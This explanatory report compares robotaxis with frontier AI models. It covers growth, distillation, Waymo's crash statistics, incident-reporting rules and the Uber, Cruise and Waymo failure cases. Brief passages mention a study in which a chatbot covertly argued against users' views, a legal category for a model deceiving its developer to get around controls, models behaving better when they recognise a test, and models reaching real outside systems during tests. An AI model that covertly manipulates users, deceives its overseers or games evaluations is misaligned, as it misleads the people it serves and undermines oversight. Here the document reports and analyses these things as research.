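The cost of each answer is also falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In an extreme case, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Robotaxi companies can't expect a similar drop. Even if Waymo eliminated every empty mile in California, the share of its miles driven with riders aboard would rise only about 1.9-fold.

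Cheaper answers haven't reduced total spending, because people ask for more of them and developers use the savings to run larger models. Alphabet's capital budget has grown, though more slowly than Google's capacity to serve its customers.

### Growth in users and the spread of a new model

The two industries' growth rates overlap more than one might expect. Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, up 200 million in two months. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives 900 million for February. The Google figures below come from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and an API lets other companies' software use the model.

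| What grew | Period | From | To | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's monthly rides in California | September 2025 to September 2026 | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 |
| Waymo's fleet, if it meets its plan | October 2026 to December 2027 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 3.8 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | February to November 2026 | 900 million | 1.2 billion | 1.5 |
| Gemini app's monthly users | Third quarter of 2025 to 2026 | 650 million | 1 billion | 1.5 |
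| Tokens per minute through Google's APIs | Third quarter of 2025 to 2026 | 7 billion | 32 billion | 4.6 |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Third quarter of 2025 to 2026 | $1.4 billion | $17 billion | 12 |

Waymo's California rides grew about as fast as the audiences of the two largest chatbots, and its planned fleet would grow much faster than either. The chatbots already have so many users that there are fewer new people to reach. Heavier use by existing customers probably explains much of the growth in tokens and revenue.

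A new AI model can reach people faster because its developer can put it into an app that a billion people already have. If OpenAI gave a new model to only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, it would reach 12 million people within a week, while Waymo's entire fleet takes about 24 weeks to give 12 million rides. Open-weight models can also spread quickly. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported more than 300 million downloads of Google's small Gemma 4 models since their release in April. Many of those were probably repeat or automatic downloads, so the number of users is smaller.

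Waymo can also update the software across its fleet quickly, but the update reaches only about 4,000 cars. The number of people it can affect next month depends on how many more cars Waymo adds. Slow fleet growth therefore limits exposure much as a permit's cap on cars does, whereas an AI developer has to limit exposure by choosing to release a model in stages.

### Local leaders and a world market

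Riders care about how soon a car will come, which depends on the cars nearby, so different companies can lead in different cities. Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide placed high in the June ranking because they grew outside the United States. They offered paid rides through Uber, Lyft, Bolt and Grab in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, mostly in cities that Waymo hadn't reached. Tesla could still start a service in Texas with only 69 robotaxis registered there that month.

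These markets will become less separate. Baidu and Waymo are both testing in London, and Waymo's list of ten target countries includes Germany, Japan and Switzerland, but not China. A company that builds cheaper cars or better software will have that advantage in every city it enters, although it will still have to win business city by city.

Uber's partnerships can help both the leading robotaxi company and its followers. Followers benefit because a small company can reach riders without building its own audience, and because Uber can send the next passenger to a rival if one partner falls behind. But one agreement can also open many cities, which lets whoever is ahead expand faster. Even Waymo, the leader, sometimes chooses to reach riders through Uber, as it does in Austin and Atlanta, where it had more than 500 cars in September.

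In frontier AI, customers in most countries can choose among the same few models, and switching can be as easy as opening another app, which hurts a leader that falls behind. Rijo cites figures from the measurement company Comscore in which ChatGPT's share of US prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore gave no margins of error, but a change of that size is unlikely to be noise. A world market therefore doesn't have to produce a permanent winner. It may make companies more anxious to release quickly, because they can lose customers everywhere at once.

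Followers in AI can also learn from the leader's product through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. They still need computers and a capable model to start from, but they avoid some of the work of discovering what good answers look like.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official said Washington considers it the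 main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability came from another model's answers.

A robotaxi company can't copy Waymo as cheaply as an AI developer can copy a rival's model. Its engineers can ride in Waymo's cars and film them, but they can't run the software through a million invented situations and record what it does. Rivals can do something close to that with a frontier model if its developer sells access to it.

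Distillation weakens the case for racing, since a lead that followers can partly copy is worth less. But it also gives the leader a reason to keep its best model inside the company, where rivals can't query it. The leader could still use the model for its own research, as it could during a long approval process.

### Products that help to build their successors

Frontier models now do some of that research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. They also recruited 24 human experts for comparison. The model used computing power in its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

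A 2.3-fold gain in that one respect speeds up research by less than 2.3 times. If experiments take half of a project's time, and better choices shorten that half by a factor of 2.3, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/2.3, or about 72% as long, which is a speedup of 1.4. Research also requires choosing problems worth working on, which the model didn't have to do in the test. The trend matters more than the current figure. If it continued for a year, the efficiency would rise 16-fold, and the parts of research that the test leaves out would become the bottleneck.

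Companies report gains in ordinary engineering as well. Pichai said a team working on Google's Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months by having models restructure the code. Executives on earnings calls pick their best examples, and restructured code is easier to check than research, but frontier developers have a lot of such work.

Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia, which helped lead the February investment in Waymo, sees a similar loop in driving and credits the company with a "compounding data advantage". This is the loop Narayanan and Kapoor described, in which driving produces data that improves the software, with fares to pay for more cars. The loop should weaken as the cars improve, because the situations they still get wrong become rarer.

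A fleet has to drive about k × M miles to see a problem k times if the problem occurs once in M miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would meet a problem that occurs once in 10 million miles about five times a quarter, and one that occurs once in 100 million miles about once every six months. For each further nine of reliability, in Karpathy's terms, a fleet must drive ten times as many miles to see the same number of failures. Even a fleet growing 3.8-fold a year takes about 1.7 years to grow tenfold. Simulation helps because engineers can replay one rare event in thousands of variations, but they first have to know what to simulate.

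Driving data also improves only the car's driving, which doesn't help engineers write software or design experiments. A frontier model that gets better at research can help with almost any part of building the next model, including choosing its data. This feedback could be much stronger than the feedback from driving data, and both industries can use it. Waymo's engineers can work with the same coding models as everyone else, so progress in frontier AI may speed up robotaxis more than Waymo's own driving data does.

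### What holds AI back

Even so, a new model doesn't reach everyone at once. The most immediate limit is computing power. Pichai said in July that Google, whose APIs were then processing 22 billion tokens a minute, remained "supply constrained". Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it needed capacity sooner than it could get it cheaply. Data centers, like robotaxi depots, take time to build even when the money is available.

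Developers also restrict access to their strongest models. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October but gave it first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. It had released Gemini 4 Argon two weeks earlier, but only to paying consumers. Free accounts had just lost access to two of their three models, and Google didn't say why. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, or about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users. If the best models are for subscribers, the billion-user figures greatly overstate how many people use them.

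Organizations may take even longer to change how they work. Nearly 90% of the hundred largest US companies by revenue use Google's Gemini Enterprise, according to Pichai, but a company counts as a user regardless of how many employees have it. In February, OpenAI had about 9 million paying business users, only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Employees can also use personal accounts at work, so official adoption probably lags behind actual use.

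None of this slows a developer's own use of a model nearly as much. The developer doesn't have to win customers or wait for another company's approval, and it decides how to divide its computers between paying users and research. When computing power is scarce, it can serve fewer customers and run more experiments. Waymo can't do the same with its cars, because taking one off the road doesn't help it design the next one.

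## Crash statistics and measures of diffuse harm

A robotaxi fleet or an AI model can hurt more people as its use grows, so checking whether it is becoming more dangerous means dividing the harm by the amount of use. Researchers can calculate this rate fairly well for Waymo's cars, but nobody can for frontier models, and better record-keeping would solve only part of the problem.

### The federal crash reports

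US crash counts for automated cars come from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, first issued in June 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which cover crashes in which the automation was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A robotaxi company has five days to report such a crash if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit, an airbag went off or a vehicle was towed.

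Companies must include less serious crashes in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. They must also include crashes with less damage if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Until June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, and they had to report every robotaxi crash, however minor. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency often took several days to follow up, and that most companies contacted it about noteworthy crashes without waiting for the formal report. Relaxing these rules seems a reasonable trade if the aim is to find defects, but it makes trends harder to read, because a drop in reports after June 2025 may only reflect the higher threshold.

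The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) called for companies to report this mileage, but they still don't have to.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. According to the company, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

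The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's crash counts. This variation is the main source of statistical error because the human data cover billions of miles.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
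| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study used the same approach over 56.7 million miles. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies report scrapes that an ordinary driver would not mention to the police, so the researchers read every crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. Only 22% of 736 crashes, across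 all companies, met or might have met that test.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The estimates are much less certain for rarer types of crash. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate (0.38 to 3.69), but that estimate is based on only three crashes.

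The two sets of results give different crash rates, but in both, Waymo's injury crash rate is a little under a fifth of the human one. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 and 1.49. Their human benchmarks for San Francisco are much further apart, at 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to police, and it gives more weight to the busy districts its cars serve. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and cover a wider urban area.

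Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the benchmark, but the benchmark would have to be badly wrong for the advantage to disappear.

### Criticisms of the human benchmark

The average human driver includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues accept this average as a baseline but say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe", and a Streetsblog USA headline (2026) calls the human bar far too low. According to Brookings, the automated-car specialist Koopman has estimated that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths. All US drivers averaged about 74 million in 2022. A robotaxi that only matched the average would be much less safe than an unimpaired driver.

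Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a reliable local crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. It can still compare itself with a stricter benchmark, people driving newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars with better safety features therefore explain very little of Waymo's lead.

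Empty cars are a more serious complication. A car driven by a person always has someone aboard to be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crashes across several companies and finds that 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for robotaxis with people aboard, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

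That result covers only how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as its crashes with injuries. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the reduction in injuries, though they probably explain some of it.

The comparison covers only the driving that Waymo does. Waymo's published rates exclude freeway driving, and the five areas get little snow. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's record on city streets in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safe its cars would be on a Denver freeway in January.

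### Zoox and Tesla

Nobody outside Zoox can calculate its crash rate, because they don't know how many miles its cars have driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* attributes 10 police-reportable crashes to Zoox's cars from 2021 to 2024, including some with a human supervising. That rate would be much lower than the rate for human drivers if the cars drove 10 million miles in that period, but much higher if they drove one million.

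Tesla has no comparable rate either. Its driverless service began after the IIHS study period ended, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo release very little mileage data or none. Figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance package, can't substitute for such a rate.

Jang's method doesn't require mileage data because it compares the kinds of crashes that robotaxis and human drivers have. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, automated cars hit another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were hit, while human drivers did both equally often. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes from turning across another car's path also made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But a company with a favorable mix of crashes could still have far too many of them.

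Waymo's good safety record isn't evidence that its rivals are safe. Brookings describes an early comparison in San Francisco in which Waymo's crash rate was slightly lower than that of human Uber drivers and considerably lower than Cruise's. Such comparisons are rare because disclosure is voluntary, and a company gains by publishing its mileage only if its crash rate is good. Riders and insurers therefore have little information for choosing between companies, so safety affects the competition less than it could. Requiring every company to report its miles would change that with little burden.

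### How many miles it takes to test a death rate

Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous fleet can drive many miles without one. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016; abstract quoted by Schneier) concluded that using deaths and injuries to show that a fleet is safe could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

The simplest case is a fleet that has had no deaths, compared with a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). We can say with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than the human rate once it has driven so far without a death that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives n = 3.0/r, which is about 275 million miles at the human rate.

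A single death raises the required distance to 435 million miles. The benchmark matters just as much. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. That rate is higher partly because it counts a fatal crash between two cars once for each car.

| Deaths, or fatal crashes, so far | Miles needed at 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million |
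|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Early in 2026, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to the company. At that pace, they passed 275 million miles in July and have now driven about 360 million. Whether this is enough for a statistically significant result on deaths depends on how many people have died. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, so its three crashes in the most serious category could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for such a result.

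Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to support the claim that they have had far fewer injury crashes and serious crashes than human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. There isn't yet enough data to claim that they kill fewer people, although that would be reasonable to expect given the other results.

The figures also combine data from many versions of the software. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need about 16 months without a death to pass the simplest test for one version, and it will usually have replaced that version long before. Confidence in a new version has to come partly from the company's testing before release and partly from assuming that the new version resembles the last one.

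### What the crash reports miss

A robotaxi can drive dangerously without hitting anything, in which case no crash report is required. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which a car would stop or slow for the bus, then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo finished updating its software on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall in December.

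The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 and asked Waymo to stop driving in the city when children take the bus, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

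The public doesn't know how many incidents there were. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog's reading of the federal filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The timing of the violations alone can't show whether the fix worked, and the query is still open. Suppose Waymo's cars met 100,000 stopped buses before the update and passed 20 of them illegally, then met 300,000 afterward and passed 30. Most of the violations would come after the update, even though it had halved the rate. Waymo may be able to count those encounters from its cars' recordings, but outsiders can't, so the public can't calculate this rate even for the best-documented robotaxi company.

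Crash reports also have gaps, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: which version of the automation the car had, whether it was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. Without the first two, outsiders can't tell whether an update made the cars worse or whether the company's own limits were working. Nearly all the narratives in the IIHS study had at least some text blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely.

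The company also writes the narrative, and its wording can mislead. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these narratives. In 26 cases the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. The accounts companies give regulators can also be incomplete, as Cruise's was after its 2023 crash.

Still, people outside the company can often see what a robotaxi does. A school district, a bus driver or a passer-by with a phone can supply evidence that the company didn't volunteer. Such evidence is much scarcer for frontier AI.

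### Why frontier AI has no crash rate

Miles are a useful denominator for crash rates because a car's exposure to crashes rises roughly in line with the distance it drives. Frontier models have no equivalent. A developer could count tokens, but it could halve its rate of harm per token by making answers twice as long. It could count users, but one person may ask for a recipe while another runs a team of agents for a week. For some dangers, such as a deliberately started epidemic, neither measure is relevant, because who has access to the model matters more than how much people use it.

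A general list of AI incidents doesn't easily yield a rate, even for self-driving cars, which unlike chatbots have miles driven to divide by. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, by autonomous miles driven in California. It found 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to the national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software faults, while the miles came from one state. The paper also urges caution about the comparison.

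AI harms are also harder to add up than crash injuries. Police across the United States grade crash injuries on one scale, from no injury to death, so a researcher can combine crashes from different cities. A model might give bad medical advice to one person, help a criminal defraud another and slightly shift the opinions of a million more. These harms have no common scale, so a single total would mostly reflect how its author weighted them.

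The third difficulty is tracing the cause. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The experiment needed 3,160 people and eight weeks to measure an average shift equivalent to about one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

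The small effect is reassuring for anyone worried about covert influence, but harm of that size would be hard to notice outside an experiment. If researchers asked people in two groups a single yes-or-no question, they would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference. Finer measurements of opinion reduce that number, but researchers still need a comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, and few suitable people would be left if most of a country used it.

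An effect that small can still matter in total. If it held for 100 million users, it would be equivalent to a million changed minds, and none of those people could tell whether the chatbot was responsible. The developer would face no compensation claims or higher insurance premiums, so it would have little reason to slow down.

Software vulnerabilities are easier to count, but the count is hard to interpret. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The larger number is good news if defenders found and repaired the flaws before any criminal knew of them, but attackers may now be able to find the same flaws just as easily.

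The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. This count doesn't measure total harm, because a flaw might affect anything from a single small business to every hospital in a country. Attackers also rarely disclose which AI model, if any, helped them.

### How developers report AI incidents

The incident rules for frontier models are built for disasters more than for statistics. California's frontier AI act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report:

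- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A robotaxi crash must be reported if it causes $1,000 of damage, even if only to a bumper. Most harm from AI falls between those two figures, and California doesn't require developers to report it. The exception is the fourth kind of incident, which can cover a failure that hasn't hurt anyone.

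The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including any death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. But a developer can report only harm that it can connect to its model, and that connection is missing for diffuse harm.

Neither law sets a common measure of use for calculating an incident rate. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. If the first summary lists five incidents and the second lists ten, readers won't be able to tell whether the models became more dangerous, people used them more, or developers reported more honestly.

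### Little warning of a first catastrophe

Robotaxi regulators can learn from accidents because most are small, happen fairly often and have an identifiable cause. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to estimate a rate within a few percentage points, see which kinds of crash persist and recall the software before the same fault kills many people. A catastrophe from frontier AI would have none of these features. The first could be enormous and could come after years that looked entirely safe.

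The formula for road deaths can also be applied to AI catastrophes. None has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the chance of one is the same every year, four years without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 53%. Ten such years would lower this limit to 26%. The models also change so much each year that the earlier years may be a poor guide to the next one. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is low, though this does not mean that the risk is high.

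People who want AI policy to follow measured results can reply that nobody has to wait for a catastrophe. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, and evaluations can provoke failures under controlled conditions. Robotaxi companies already rely on such evidence. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

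Evaluations also supply the missing denominator, because the tester knows how many chances the model had to fail. They are cheap enough to repeat far more times than any test on a track. If a model has no failures in 3 million independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million trials under those conditions. AI models have also entered real companies' systems during tests, and such near misses let developers correct problems before they cause worse damage.

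This is the best answer available, and it justifies spending a lot more on evaluations, but it is weaker for AI than for cars. Waymo could reconstruct real fatal crashes because people have had so many, while AI developers have no record of past catastrophes and must imagine what might lead to one. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Even a true rate just under one in a million could be too high. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users made one request a week, that rate would produce nearly 1,200 failures a week.

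We can predict disasters from near misses only if we know how often one leads to the other, and that ratio can change with the technology. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have one crash involving serious injury or death for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were three. The human ratio happened to overestimate serious robotaxi crashes. Nobody has a comparable ratio for frontier AI, and underestimating disasters there would do much more harm.

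Someone also has to find out about the near miss. A school district doesn't need Waymo's help to document a robotaxi passing its buses. When a model misbehaves during internal deployment, the evidence is usually in the developer's logs, so outsiders depend on the developer, or on an evaluator with access, to look for the evidence and report it.

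## Case reports: what was stopped after failures, and by whom

Once someone finds a failure, someone has to stop the system, and someone later has to decide when it may restart. In the robotaxi industry, Uber, Cruise and Waymo have each gone through this publicly. The closest AI cases, both from 2026, are a pause at OpenAI in September and a group of tests at several developers in which the tests reached real outside systems.

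### Uber's test crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

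The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It labeled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The employee had been looking at a phone.

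Uber had also turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. The built-in system avoided the crash in 17 of the 20 variations Volvo simulated. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the main cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

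Uber stopped its road tests in every city the next day. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state on March 26, when the company had already stopped. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car and at lower speeds.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged its safety driver, who had not designed any of the system. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, the only criminal penalty in the case.

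Among rivals, Toyota and Nvidia paused their own road tests, while Waymo kept driving. Waymo's chief executive said its cars would have handled the situation, and nine days after the crash the company announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis.

Direct evidence shows that some people at Uber thought they were in a race. Anthony Levandowski, who led its self-driving work until 2017, said so in a text message to the chief executive, which became public when Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets. But both men had left their jobs before Uber cut its crews to one person. A few days after the crash, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo reported about 5,600. Uber still hoped to carry passengers without a driver by the end of that year.

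A company that far behind had a motive to hurry, so it is reasonable to infer that competition shaped the decision to use a smaller crew. Uber, however, said it dropped the second person because that person mostly took notes that staff could get from the car's logs. The NTSB's statement of causes doesn't mention competition, and its findings don't describe anyone weighing a second crew member against a launch date.

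### Cruise's incomplete account

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

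Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. The firm's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging on October 3, the day Cruise met several agencies. Staff planned to play the full video instead of describing the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted playback, and nobody described it aloud. California's DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days later.

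On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits and said that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. This was 22 days after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. If the DMV had seen footage of the dragging on the first day, it could have acted about three weeks earlier. Because of the delay, other people rode in or walked near cars with the same fault.

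Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive. Working for the company may have inclined the firm to that view. Cruise later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

Cruise paid $500,000 in that settlement, plus $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. It also reportedly paid the pedestrian at least $8 million. The three penalties come to about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into the company. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, since it never carried paying passengers without a driver again. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

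Competition clearly contributed to that last decision, since GM cited an increasingly competitive market as well as the time and money needed to grow the business. The evidence that competition caused the earlier failures is weaker. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that company insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that Cruise's chief executive wanted to dominate Waymo. The insiders knew the company well, but they were explaining a disaster after it had happened, when it is easy to come up with such explanations. Quinn Emanuel's findings cover how Cruise treated regulators and include little about how it treated rivals.

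Cruise's failure doesn't seem to have turned regulators against Waymo, its main rival. Waymo kept operating throughout and received permission to charge for rides in Los Angeles five months after the crash. The California Assembly Transportation Committee has since described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit for automated cars in the state.

### Waymo's freeway failures

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes the company's chronology. One car in Phoenix passed a ramp closure sign on April 11, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars received information about planned closures.

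On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars. It was the fleet's sixth recall, according to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

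Waymo installed the new software between June 16 and June 29 and began to resume freeway operations on June 25. Passengers could not ride on freeways again until late July, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the first trips were probably tests.

As far as the public record shows, Waymo made all the important decisions that spring, ordering the stop, designing the fix and choosing when to resume. The company told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators itself. Filing a recall committed Waymo to a remedy, but NHTSA does not approve remedies before companies install them.

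The remedy did not solve the problem. In its next recall report, Waymo listed eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6 Waymo updated the software to keep cars away from closed lanes, but on November 9 three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

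That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The pace had barely changed, but the risk per mile may have, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn. Outsiders would need its freeway mileage for both periods to know.

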